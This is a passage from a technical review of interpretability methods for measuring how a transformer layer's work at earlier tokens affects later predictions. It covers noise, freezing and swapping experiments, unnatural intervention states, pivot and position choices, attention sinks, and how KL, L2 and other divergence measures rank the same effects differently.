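| Questions about a paragraph, Yi-6B | From layer 25 | Never fully |
| Questions about a paragraph, Mistral-7B | From layer 30 | Never fully |

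At 60% of the model's depth, noise ruins the answers about capitals, but freezing does not. The later tokens must therefore still be reading the context there, but the information they use was already in place by about half depth. In arithmetic, the model keeps reading the context almost to the top layer, although nothing that the upper half of the layers adds to the earlier tokens affects the answer. The model may stop reading the context somewhat lower than the noise results suggest, because random vectors can also disturb the layers that receive them.

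Freezing is also a stricter test than skipping one layer at a time, because sixteen layers might each have a small effect when skipped alone but a large effect when skipped together. For capitals, removing all sixteen layers' processing of the context at once left accuracy about the same.

In a third experiment, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz swapped states between prompts. In "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the states of "Italy" at one layer with the states of "France" at the same layer of another prompt. When they did this in the lower layers, the model answered "Paris". In about the top third, it still answered "Rome". The change happened close to the layer where the models began to tolerate noise, which suggests that on this task noise did harm mainly by removing information. The swap alone could not show that the final token's state already contained the country, because a token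 in between, such as the question mark, might have copied it and passed it on later. Adding noise to all the previous tokens destroys such copies too.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also skipped the attention sublayer in all layers from k upward. On three of the four tasks this had about the same effect as shuffling, but arithmetic fell to chance in every case. They suggest that arithmetic may need attention through the top layers because every token is critical to the answer. That does not fit well with their noise result, since noise in the top 10% of layers destroyed the previous tokens' states there and did little harm. Skipping attention also removes each token's attention to itself and whatever the heads add regardless of the text, and one of these losses may have caused the drop in arithmetic.

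Li and Janson used a milder version, replacing the attention outputs at the last token with learned constants in all layers above a certain depth. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the resulting loss fell below 0.01 when the constants started at around layer 35. From there on, the prediction at the last token depended on almost no further information from the context.

### Wrong information, missing information and noise

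Replacing a component's output with its output from another prompt can do more damage than replacing it with zero. *Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared the two replacements at the last token on the same components of GPT-2 small, using outputs from similar prompts. The model completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". Replacing the first layer's MLP output with the one from the prompt "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th among the predicted tokens.

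Guo and colleagues scored each component by the average squared change in the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, relative to the natural variance of that margin. On factual prompts, the first MLP ranked first of 24 sublayers under swapping but only ninth under zero ablation, and its swap score was 2.31 times its zeroing score. For the late MLPs, the two scores were about equal or the zeroing score was higher. These are not future effects, because the interventions altered the last token itself. The results still suggest that a depth profile made with swaps could give early layers more weight than one made with skips.

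Causal tracing involves a similar choice, since the experimenter has to corrupt the prompt before restoring anything. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, as Meng and colleagues did, with replacing those tokens by similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" by "The Colosseum". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored the outputs of several neighboring MLPs at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with Gaussian noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many MLPs they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

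Zhang and Nanda suspected that the noise was breaking the model's usual mechanism, and found some evidence in sentences with two names like the one about Mary and John. Certain attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the name that should come next, and in intact prompts they give it 58% of their attention on average. After token replacement, the heads work as before but attend to the other name. After Gaussian noise, they give 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the outputs of the heads that determine where they attend restored all of the model's preference for the right name after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had damaged more than the information it was meant to remove. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever suitable pairs of prompts exist.

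The choice of metric also changed which components Zhang and Nanda found. One attention head in GPT-2 small makes the right name less likely. After token replacement, the right name has an average probability of only 3%, so restoring this head's output can lower it by at most three percentage points on average. The head therefore did not stand out when they measured probability. It did when they measured the difference between the logits of the two names, which has no lower limit. For this reason, they prefer the logit difference to the probability of the right answer. They also consider KL divergence reasonable, because it covers the whole predicted distribution. KL divergence is easier to apply to ordinary text, where there is no single pair of right and wrong answers to compare.

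### States that never occur naturally

All of these interventions can produce states that the intact model would never produce. The layers above may then perform computation that never happens on ordinary text, in which case the change in the predictions partly reflects that computation.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues examined three common intervention methods and found that all of them moved states away from the model's natural distribution. They call a divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, for example because the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part to zero. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that natural states leave inactive.

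In one small example, a unit adds the first two entries of a state, subtracts the last two, and fires if the result is positive. States of class A are [1, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 1, 1, 0], and states of class B are [0, 0, 1, 0] or [0, 0, 1, 1]. The unit computes 0, 0, −1 and −2 for them, so it never fires. To turn a B state into an A state, the experimenter adds the average A state minus the average B state, which is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5]. The first B state becomes [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5], the unit computes 0.5 and fires, and the network outputs A. This output comes entirely from a unit that no natural state activates, even though the experiment appears to confirm that the network uses the added vector to recognize A.

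Grant and colleagues also describe dormant changes, where an altered state has no visible effect in one context but flips the answer in another. Such a change could be present even when the measured future effect is zero on one set of texts.

A divergence doesn't undermine the claim that skipping a layer changes later predictions, because that claim holds however the change came about. But it can make the evidence misleading if the claim is that later tokens normally use what the layer adds, because the change may come from an unnatural reaction in the layers above.

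Smaller changes to the layer's output also carry less risk of mistaking its interactions with other components for its own effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that an effect measured by activation patching includes interactions between the patched component and others. These interactions grow with the distance between the original and inserted states, and are negligible if the model responds almost linearly between those states.

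One safeguard is to measure how far the altered state lies from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much natural states vary in each direction. The library marks a distant state as pernicious if patching it in also has a sizable effect. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) adds a control position. Interventions at one token and at the next moved the states about equally far from natural ones, but only those at the first token strongly affected the model's expressed confidence, so distance alone could not explain the difference.

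*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, September 2026) presents a benchmark showing that distance is a poor guide to whether an intervention worked through the wrong mechanism. Nobody knows which successful interventions used the right mechanism in an unmodified model, so Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

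In each configuration, Liu and Chen added 24 units above the layer where they intervened. Each unit had a threshold slightly higher than any value it reached on the benchmark prompts, so without an intervention the units did not fire and the model's answers did not change. If an intervention pushed a later state past a threshold, the unit fired and could change the answer. Liu and Chen then switched the added units off to see whether a successful intervention had depended on them. The benchmark covers 928 configurations and 1,405,500 interventions.

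Liu and Chen scored each detection method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one. A score of 0.5 is chance. Two distance measures, one to the nearest natural state and one to the local pattern of natural states, scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were, probably because a small push could change the answer through the planted units, while the model's own mechanism often needed a larger one. The Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, scoring from 0.28 to 0.82.

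Their own method instead reruns the altered model while keeping each MLP neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their natural range. In a harder version, where every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity raised it to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the verb task in Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed near chance on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-2, so the problem of unnatural combinations remains unsolved.

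Interventions found by training were especially likely to work through the planted pathways. Liu and Chen used gradient descent to search for a direction in the residual stream that would switch the answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted units drove neurons outside their natural range, 81% to 100% of the successful switches came mainly through those units. Learned constants may have the same problem, since they are also found by gradient descent. The constants are trained to keep the predictions intact, so an unnatural pathway could make a layer's effect look too small. Liu and Chen did not test this.

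In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural range, and none did when Liu and Chen swapped in a whole state from another prompt. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task looked suspicious when they excluded the most important natural directions from the search. However, the check can miss successes that use the wrong mechanism. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of those that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unnatural combinations.

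These rates may not apply to future-effect measurements. Each intervention in the benchmark changed the state of a single token, and none was a layer skip, a zero ablation or a fully random vector. A layer skip before the pivot changes the state of every context token. Those changes can reach later tokens only through attention, and Liu and Chen's detector does not cover pathways that run through attention.

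## Where to place the pivot and which later tokens to measure

In the standard protocol, the experimenter skips the layer at every position up to the pivot and measures the predictions at every position after it. An experimenter can instead choose separately which positions to alter, where to put the boundary, and which of the remaining positions to measure. For example, they could skip the layer only at tokens 20 to 40 and measure the predictions only at tokens 80 to 90. The table shows five designs.

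| Design | Positions altered | Positions read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random pivot | Everything up to a random position | Everything after it |
| Pivot within the answer | The question and the start of the answer | The rest of the answer |
| Pivot at the end of the prompt | The prompt | The answer |
| Single token | One context token | The answer |
| Held-out positions | A random set of positions | Masked positions outside that set |

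### Where the pivot falls

For their heat maps, Csordás and colleagues drew the pivot at random from anywhere in the text except its ends. As a result, the skip includes early tokens more often than late ones. In a text of 100 tokens, it includes token 10 for about 90% of the possible pivots and token 90 for only about 10%. The measurements, in contrast, cover late tokens more often than early ones. The skip always includes the first token, which causes a separate problem.

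A random pivot also mixes predictions of text that is hard to guess with predictions of text that follows from the context. In a math problem, the wording of the question is hard to guess, but much of the answer follows from the question. If the pivot falls early in the question, many of the measured predictions are of the rest of the question, and a layer that prepares information for the solution may have little effect on them.

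Csordás and colleagues avoided this when they computed their depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect. They sampled several pivots from within the answer, so every measured prediction was about the answer. But the layer is then skipped for the whole question and part of the answer, so the result does not show whether later predictions depended on the layer's output for the question or for the answer. A pivot early in the answer separates these two effects better than a late one and leaves more tokens to measure.

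Teacher forcing complicates the measurement because it gives the model the intermediate results of a worked solution. Suppose the answer contains "5 × 12 = 60" just after the pivot. When predicting later tokens, the model can take the 60 directly from the text, at a position where the layer worked normally. Those predictions may depend very little on the context, even if the model would have needed the context to work out the 60.

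A pivot at the last token of the prompt would suit the practical question of how much the layer's processing of the prompt matters for the answer. However, the measurement would miss the answer's first token, which is a problem when the answer is short. If the prompt is "The capital of Italy is" and the answer is "Rome", the model predicts "Rome" at the position of "is". That position is the pivot, which the protocol excludes, so the measurement would cover only what comes after "Rome". To include the first token of the answer, the experimenter has to move the pivot back by one token, so that the layer works normally at "is".

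### One altered token or a scattered set

Residual erasure alters one token at one layer at a time. Repeating it for every token and layer shows which tokens matter and up to what depth, while skipping a layer at all context tokens gives only one number per layer.

The same design works with a layer skip, but with 60 context tokens and 32 layers, it takes 1,920 altered runs instead of 32. The single-token effects also may not add up to the effect of skipping the layer at all the tokens together. Effects of opposite sign can cancel, as in the toy model, and redundancy can hide effects from single-token tests. If a layer writes the same information at two tokens, altering one copy leaves the other available to later tokens, so each single-token test may show no effect even though the predictions depend on having at least one copy.

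For the protein models without left-to-right order, Siji and colleagues altered a random set of positions instead of every position up to a pivot. They drew four such sets for each protein and kept the maximum. They also tried measuring the effect at all the unaltered positions, masked or not, and saw similar trends.

The pivot is a sensible substitute for the protein design, but it measures something slightly different. With a pivot, every token before the boundary is altered, and a measured token may be far from the nearest altered one. In the protein design, altered and intact positions are mixed together. If half the positions are altered, a measured position has at least one altered neighbor about 75% of the time. The model can also use many intact positions on both sides of it, some of which may carry the same information as the altered ones. The two designs could therefore give different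 profiles for the same model.

### Another meaning of "pivot"

Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, uses the word "pivot" for a measured position, not for the last altered one. The method looks for points in a model's written reasoning where the model might have gone a different way, and then tests which earlier passages influenced the prediction there. Each position gets a score:

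score = entropy + (1 − margin) + ½ × shift

Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The shift compares the average prediction over the five positions before with the average over the five positions after, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ. If two tokens have a probability of 50% each, the first two terms add up to 0.69 + 1 = 1.69, with entropy in nats. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, they add up to 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. Chang takes the eight highest-scoring positions that are at least four tokens apart.

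The intervention also differs from a layer skip. Chang divides the reasoning into chunks of 16 tokens and blocks one pivot's attention to one earlier chunk at a time. To do this, Chang sets the pivot's attention scores for that chunk to minus infinity in every head of every layer, so that the softmax gives the chunk zero weight. Chang then measures the change in the prediction at the pivot itself. The text and the states of the context tokens do not change.

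Since the block covers all layers at once, it cannot show what any one layer contributed. It also removes only the direct links between the chunk and the pivot, so information from the chunk can still reach the pivot through a token between them.

Chang's control experiment is relevant to depth profiles because it shows how much the choice of measured positions matters. In a small reasoning model, blocking attention had a larger effect at the selected pivots than at matched random spans on 355 of 500 math problems. The context's influence was also uneven, with the top 5% of chunks accounting for about 23% to 28% of the total across four models. A depth profile measured only at uncertain positions would probably show larger effects than one measured everywhere, but whether its shape would differ is an open question.

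### How far ahead to read

The experimenter can measure the effect at just the first position after the pivot, over a window of a few tokens, or over all the remaining text. These choices can give different results for the same layer.

At the first position after the pivot, almost everything the model can attend to is altered. With the pivot at token 60, the model at position 61 can attend to 61 tokens, 60 of them altered. At position 100, it can attend to 100 tokens, and still only 60 are altered. An effect may therefore shrink with distance just because more intact tokens are available. The nearest positions have a drawback too, because predictions there often complete a word or phrase. A layer that only helps to complete phrases could score high at the next token and close to zero 20 tokens later.

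Measuring every token after the pivot gives more weight to short distances than to long ones. In a text of 100 tokens, about half of all pairs of a pivot and a later position are less than 30 tokens apart, because long distances fit only when the pivot is early. The distribution of distances also changes with the length of the text. Using a fixed window, or plotting a separate curve of effect against distance, avoids this.

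The experimenter then has to combine the changes measured at the later positions. Suppose that, of 40 later positions, skipping layer A changes the prediction by 0.8 at one and not at all at the rest, while skipping layer B changes it by 0.05 at all 40.

| Layer | Mean over 40 positions | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Layer B's mean effect is more than twice layer A's, but layer A's maximum effect is 16 times layer B's.

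Csordás and colleagues chose the maximum because a model may use some late layers only rarely, when a deep computation requires them. An average could hide such a layer. But a maximum grows with the amount of data. If 1% of positions show a large effect and are scattered independently, a sample of 40 positions has a 33% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 400 has a 98% chance. Studies that report maxima over different numbers of positions are therefore hard to compare.

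One of their own experiments shows how a maximum can mislead. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found that the maximum effects of its later layers had increased, which suggested that the model had learned to compute more deeply. But in individual examples, the change was mostly confined to the last one or two tokens before the prediction. Reporting the mean and the maximum together, with the distance at which the maximum occurs, would have shown immediately that the change was mostly local.

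### Noël's experiment on measurement position

The clearest evidence that token positions can distort a comparison comes from work on features rather than layers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list called a dictionary. To test whether a feature matters, researchers subtract it from the state at one token and measure the KL divergence between the predictions with and without it.

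A feature is active at many tokens, so the researcher has to pick one, usually the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary. If two dictionaries for the same model contain almost the same feature but it peaks at a different token in each, the researcher compares the dictionaries at different places without noticing.

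Noël first checked how often this happens in six dictionaries that Google released for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. After matching similar features across dictionaries, Noël found that the token was the same for only 30% to 48% of the matched features, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even among nearly identical features, the highest figure was about 60%.

To measure the consequences, Noël trained six dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and six for Gemma-3-1B. The six in each set started from the same initial values, so that a given feature meant the same thing in each, and differed only in training choices such as the learning rate or the order of the texts. On average, two dictionaries from the same set had the same top token for 13.9% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 11.3% in Gemma-3-1B. In Gemma-2-2B, picking at random among the tokens where each feature was active would have given 3.5%.

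Noël then split the variance of the measured effects into parts. The part of interest is the interaction between feature and dictionary, which reflects how much a particular feature's importance differs between dictionaries.

| Model | Each dictionary at its own tokens | All dictionaries at shared tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B (93 features) | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B (53 features) | 11.9% | 2.4% |

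Both columns cover the same features, so most of the apparent disagreement came from the positions. The 0.0% means that the interaction was too small to detect. The result depends somewhat on how one picks the shared tokens. Noël tried two rules, both limited to tokens where the feature was active in all six dictionaries. The main rule ranked these tokens by the feature's lowest activity in any dictionary. Avoiding tokens where the feature was barely active in one dictionary could make the dictionaries look more alike than they are. The second rule ranked tokens by average activity. Under that rule, the figure stayed at 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but was 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B, so about half of the improvement in the smaller model remained.

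Agreement on the top token in Gemma-2-2B fell from 18.1% to 10.0% when the evaluation set grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, because the larger set had more tokens to choose from. In one analysis of the same model, variation between tokens for a single feature in a single dictionary made up 67.4% of the total variance. There is no obvious way to correct for this variation, since the token's place in the text and the feature's activity there explained only 0.5% of it. The practical remedy is to measure at several positions and use the same positions for everything being compared.

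A few features also dominated the totals. In nine released dictionaries, the largest effect among 300 features was between 33 and 464 times the median. Noël recommends removing the largest cases one by one and recomputing the result each time, to see whether it depends on only a few of them. The same check would suit a depth profile if positions were removed instead of features.

Noël also measured how far an effect extends past the altered token. The table gives the divergence three tokens later, divided by the divergence at the altered token. Each row covers 300 features.

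| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | Layers remaining above | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 20 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.360 |
| 19 | 6 | 0.078 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.021 |

The ratio falls 18-fold from the first row to the last. This may be because fewer layers remain to pass the change on, but the data did not fit the curve Noël had predicted from that explanation.

### What carries over from features to layers

The percentages in Noël's variance analysis don't apply to skipping a layer, because they measure disagreement between dictionaries and a layer skip uses no dictionary. A layer also adds something at every token, so the experimenter doesn't have to look for a token where it is active. Choosing the pivot at random keeps the layer under test from influencing where the measurement takes place.

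If the profile reports the largest effect for each layer, each layer gets its own most favorable position, as each dictionary did. The score of layer 5 may come from token 61 of one text and the score of layer 20 from token 95 of another. Choosing pivots by a model's own uncertainty, as in Chang's method, would cause a similar problem when comparing two models, because their pivots would fall at different places in the text. Averaging over the same pivots and measured positions for every layer and model avoids both problems. If the models split text into tokens differently, pivots need to be matched by their place in the original text.

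The 18-fold decline is relevant to layers but is not an estimate for them. At the altered token, a feature can act on the prediction directly. Three tokens later, it can act only through attention, as in a future effect. The ratio therefore compares an effect on a later prediction with one on the current prediction, and it can fall because the later effect shrinks or because the current effect grows. Noël also removed one feature at one token, while a depth profile removes everything a layer adds at all context tokens. Predictions three positions after the pivot might change much more when the model can attend to so many altered tokens. Noël's study also used only two models, both from the Gemma family.

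### The first token and the attention sink

Noël found that the first token needs separate treatment. Gemma's input texts start with a special marker, and the dictionary reproduced the state at that position so badly that including it lowered the share of variance explained from 0.863 to −3.5. The first token causes a different problem in a depth profile, because later tokens depend on it in an unusual way.

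In many models, attention heads put much of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is, and such a token is called an attention sink. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. The first token's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing. The first token's state usually also contains massive activations, a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than normal.

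Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, showed that one sublayer can be responsible for both the first token's unusually large state and the attention sink. In Llama 3 8B, they removed only the output of the first layer's MLP at the first token. The first token's state then stayed within twice the length of the other states, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length. They measured the sink as the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, and this share fell from between 85% and 100% to zero.

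Skipping the first layer at all context tokens removes that same output. Suppose a head at a later token normally gives 90% of its attention to the first token and 10% to the others. If the first token's weight drops to zero, the other weights grow tenfold, and so does what the head adds. When this happens in most heads of most layers, the predictions can change a great deal. This effect is real, because the later tokens did depend on what the layer computed at the first token, but it would appear even if nothing the layer computed about the rest of the text mattered.

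The affected layer differs between models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the massive activations in Qwen3-4B to layer 7, with attention sinks appearing in the next layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them to the MLPs of layers 4 and 5 in Qwen2.5-7B, layer 5 in Qwen2.5-14B, and layer 7 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. If a depth profile peaked at exactly these layers, that would be a reason to suspect that the attention sink is the cause. In some models, such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the activations build up in several stages, and removing one stage has only a partial effect. The problem would then be smaller at each layer but affect more layers.

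Late layers can be affected as well. Sun and colleagues found that one or a few sublayers near the top cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, these are the MLPs of layers 35 and 36, the last two. If the experimenter skips layer 35 at the context tokens, the first token enters layer 36 with activations that layer 35 would normally reduce. Csordás and colleagues found that a few layers at the top of Llama 3.1 70B have an unexpected effect on later computation. Cancellation of massive activations is one possible cause, but their experiments do not test it.

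*What Layers When* (2025) provides further evidence that the first token is special. It trains gates that control how much of each sublayer's output the model keeps at each token. The gates gave the marker at the start of the text exceptionally high importance in all layers. Punctuation also scored high.

### A control for the first token

A simple control is to exempt the first token. For each layer, the experimenter makes three altered runs on the same text:

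| Where the layer is skipped | What the result measures |
| --- | --- |
| All context tokens | The usual future effect |
| All context tokens except the first | The effect of the layer's work on the rest of the context |
| The first token only | The effect of its work at the first token, including any through the sink |

If the first and third runs show similar effects and the second shows almost none, the layer's apparent importance comes from the first token. The effects in the second and third runs need not add up to the effect in the first, for the same reasons that single-token effects do not add up.

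Exempting the first token loses no information about the text when that token is a fixed marker. The causal mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so its state at each layer is the same in every text. Some models, including Qwen3-4B, don't add a marker, so the first token is an ordinary word. The experimenter can then start every text with the same word and exempt that word. Massive activations sometimes appear at delimiters too, and they are easy to find in the saved states of the intact run because the vectors there are very long.

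Mean ablation can provide the same protection if the experimenter computes a separate average for the first position. With a fixed marker, the layer's output there never varies, so the average equals the actual output and the sink is preserved. A single average over all positions would not match that output, and it can also cause problems at other positions. If one state in a 100-token text is 1,000 times as long as the others, it adds a component to the average that is ten times as long as a typical state. Csordás and colleagues averaged over positions to get the uninformative state for residual erasure. If they included the first token, their replacement state may have resembled a sink in some layers.

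No published depth profile appears to have exempted the first token. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both describe skipping the layer at all positions up to the pivot, with no exception. We therefore don't know how much of the large effect of early layers comes from the sink. The control needs no new method and at most triples the number of altered runs.

### What to report about positions

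Noël checked five published papers that measure the effect of single features. One described a single hand-picked token, and Noël found no statement of the position in the other four. For a future effect, a reader needs to know:

1. Which positions the experimenter altered, and whether these included the first token and other special tokens.
2. How the experimenter selected the pivots, from which part of the text, and how many for each text.
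3. Which positions the experimenter read, counted from the pivot, and whether the pivot was one of them.
4. Whether every layer and every model used the same pivots and measured positions.
5. How many positions, pivots and texts went into each number, and whether it is a mean, a median or a maximum.

A complete statement of the method can be short, as in this example: "We skipped each layer at tokens 2 to p and read the predictions at positions p + 1 to p + 20. We drew five values of p from the first half of each answer and used the same ones for all layers. We report the mean and the maximum over 20 texts."

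## Turning changed predictions into a number

At every position after the pivot, the experimenter has two probability distributions over the vocabulary, one from the intact model and one from the altered model. To draw a depth profile, they need a number for how far apart the two distributions are at each position, and a way to combine these numbers over positions and texts. Either choice can change which layer looks most important.

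### One example, several answers

Suppose a text so far reads "She poured a cup of", and the vocabulary has only three words. The intact model gives "tea" a probability of 0.90, "coffee" 0.09 and "milk" 0.01. Intervention A changes these to 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. Intervention B changes them to 0.90, 0.09999999 and 0.00000001. A moves 0.20 of the probability from "tea" to "coffee". B makes "milk" a million times less likely, but moves only about 0.01 of the probability.

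| Measure | Intervention A | Intervention B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence, intact to altered (nats) | 0.121 | 0.129 |
| KL divergence, altered to intact (nats) | 0.163 | 0.011 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.034 | 0.0036 |
| L2 distance | 0.283 | 0.014 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Change in logit difference, "tea" against "coffee" | −1.42 | −0.11 |
| Change in log-probability of "tea" | −0.25 | 0 |
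| Does the top word change? | No | No |

B has a slightly larger effect than A under the most common measure, the KL divergence from the intact predictions to the altered ones, but A's effect is 20 times larger than B's under the L2 distance.

### Measures of the whole prediction

Write p(v) for the intact probability of a word v and q(v) for the altered one. The KL divergence from intact to altered is

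KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln[p(v)/q(v)]

The logarithm is the amount by which a word's log-probability falls, so the KL divergence is the average fall, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Under B, the log-probability of "milk" falls by 13.8 nats. The intact model gives "milk" a probability of only 1%, but the word still contributes 0.138 to B's score, which is more than A's whole score. Each further tenfold cut in the probability of "milk" would add another 0.023, without limit.

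The reverse direction, KL(q‖p), uses the altered probabilities as weights. "Milk" then has almost no weight, and A scores about 15 times higher than B. This direction reacts most to words that have almost no probability in the intact model but not in the altered one. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the direction from intact to altered because the aim is to measure how much of the original model's behavior the alteration disturbs. A paper should always state which direction it uses.

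The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

Since m(v) is at least half of p(v) and half of q(v), neither ratio inside the logarithms can exceed 2, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) chose it for this reason in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, because a word in their experiments could be likely in one run and have almost no probability in the other, which can make the KL divergence arbitrarily large. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, adds that it still works when software keeps only the most likely words and some therefore have a probability of exactly zero in one distribution. However, it hardly depends on how far an unlikely word's probability has fallen, so it is almost the same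 whether the probability of "milk" drops to 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁸⁰.

The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance ‖p − q‖. Csordás and colleagues used it for their profiles because the plots were clearer than with KL divergence, though they call it a non-standard choice. It understates changes in predictions that spread over many words. If an intervention moves 0.2 of the probability from one word to another, the L2 distance is 0.283. If it moves the same 0.2 from a hundred words to a hundred others, in equal shares, the distance is only 0.028.

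Total variation, half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)|, is the amount of probability that has moved, and it is 0.2 in both cases. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) prefer it to KL divergence because its size is easy to interpret. They report 1 minus the total variation, which is the probability that the two distributions share. At a value of 0.99, the two models would pick the same token 99% of the time if their random draws were coordinated to agree as often as possible.

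### Measures of selected words

The logit difference compares two chosen words. The softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, so the logit of "tea" minus the logit of "coffee" equals ln[p(tea)/p(coffee)]. This difference falls from 2.30 to 0.88 under A and to 2.20 under B. For "tea" and "milk", it falls from 4.50 to 4.25 under A but rises to 18.3 under B, so whether A or B shows the larger change depends on the pair.

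Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree. Layers add to the residual stream, and a given addition changes the logit difference by a roughly fixed amount, whereas its effect on a probability depends on the starting probability. Choosing the right pair of tokens also removes irrelevant changes. For example, if an intervention lowers the logits of all drinks equally, the difference between "tea" and "coffee" stays the same.

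They mainly warn about interventions that simply break the model. A broken model tends toward giving every token equal probability, which pulls any logit difference toward zero and can look like the loss of one specific piece of knowledge. To guard against this in experiments with two possible answers, *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a switch from one answer to the other only if their combined probability is still at least 0.30.

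The target log-probability is the log-probability of the word that comes next in the text. If that word is "tea", its log-probability falls by 0.25 under A and stays the same under B. If the word is "milk", its log-probability stays the same under A and falls by 13.8 under B. If the word is "coffee", its log-probability rises under both. A single token is therefore weak evidence of an intervention's effect, but the average change over many tokens shows whether the altered model predicts real text worse. Gains and losses can cancel in this average, so it can be zero even when the predictions changed.

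The average target log-probability can be nearly as useful as the KL divergence. *Understanding Layer Patching in Model Size Interpolation* (2026) compared criteria for choosing which layers to patch. Perplexity, which is computed from the average target log-probability, did about as well as KL divergence on classification tasks, but KL divergence was more consistent on text generation. Both clearly beat the cosine similarity of internal states.

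Top-1 disagreement is the share of positions where the most likely word changes. It does not count shifts that leave the most likely word the same, including A's shift of 20 percentage points. Felicio proves that the most likely word can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap between the two highest probabilities. In the example the gap is 0.81, so an intervention would have to move at least 0.405 of the probability to change the most likely word.

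But when the top two words are nearly tied, a tiny change is enough to switch their order. Many models compute logits in a 16-bit format so coarse that the top two words sometimes have exactly the same logit. Felicio found such ties at 0.15% to 6.21% of positions, depending on the model and text. For late layers, whose future effects are small, ties could account for much of the measured disagreement. Computing the final output step in 32-bit precision avoids most of these ties.

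### Why KL profiles look steeper

Felicio's argument about small changes explains much of the disagreement between measures. If an intervention shifts the logits by a small amount ε, the L2 distance and the total variation grow in proportion to ε, but the KL divergence grows in proportion to ε². For small shifts,

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var(Δz)

where Δz is the change in each word's logit and the variance uses the intact probabilities as weights. A layer that shifts the logits four times as much as another therefore has about 16 times the KL divergence. In the three-layer toy model, where the shift was not small, a factor of four in the logit became a factor of 28 in KL divergence but only about 9 in the L2 distance.

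The same model can thus have a steeper depth profile in KL divergence than in L2 distance, with late layers looking closer to zero. This may be why Csordás and colleagues found L2 plots clearer, since a few very large values would take up most of the color scale in a KL plot. Taking the square root of the KL divergence removes most of the difference between the two profiles.

Felicio tested how these measures relate to top-1 disagreement on 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The nine kinds of alteration included lower-precision weights, deleted weights and removed layers. Top-1 disagreement was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the ratios between 0.89 and 1.29. However, at an average KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the top word changed at about 1.3% to 5.7% of positions, depending on the model and text. At the same KL divergence, removing layers changed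 about 5% fewer top words than other alterations did. These alterations applied at every position, so the ratios may differ for a layer skip that stops at the pivot.
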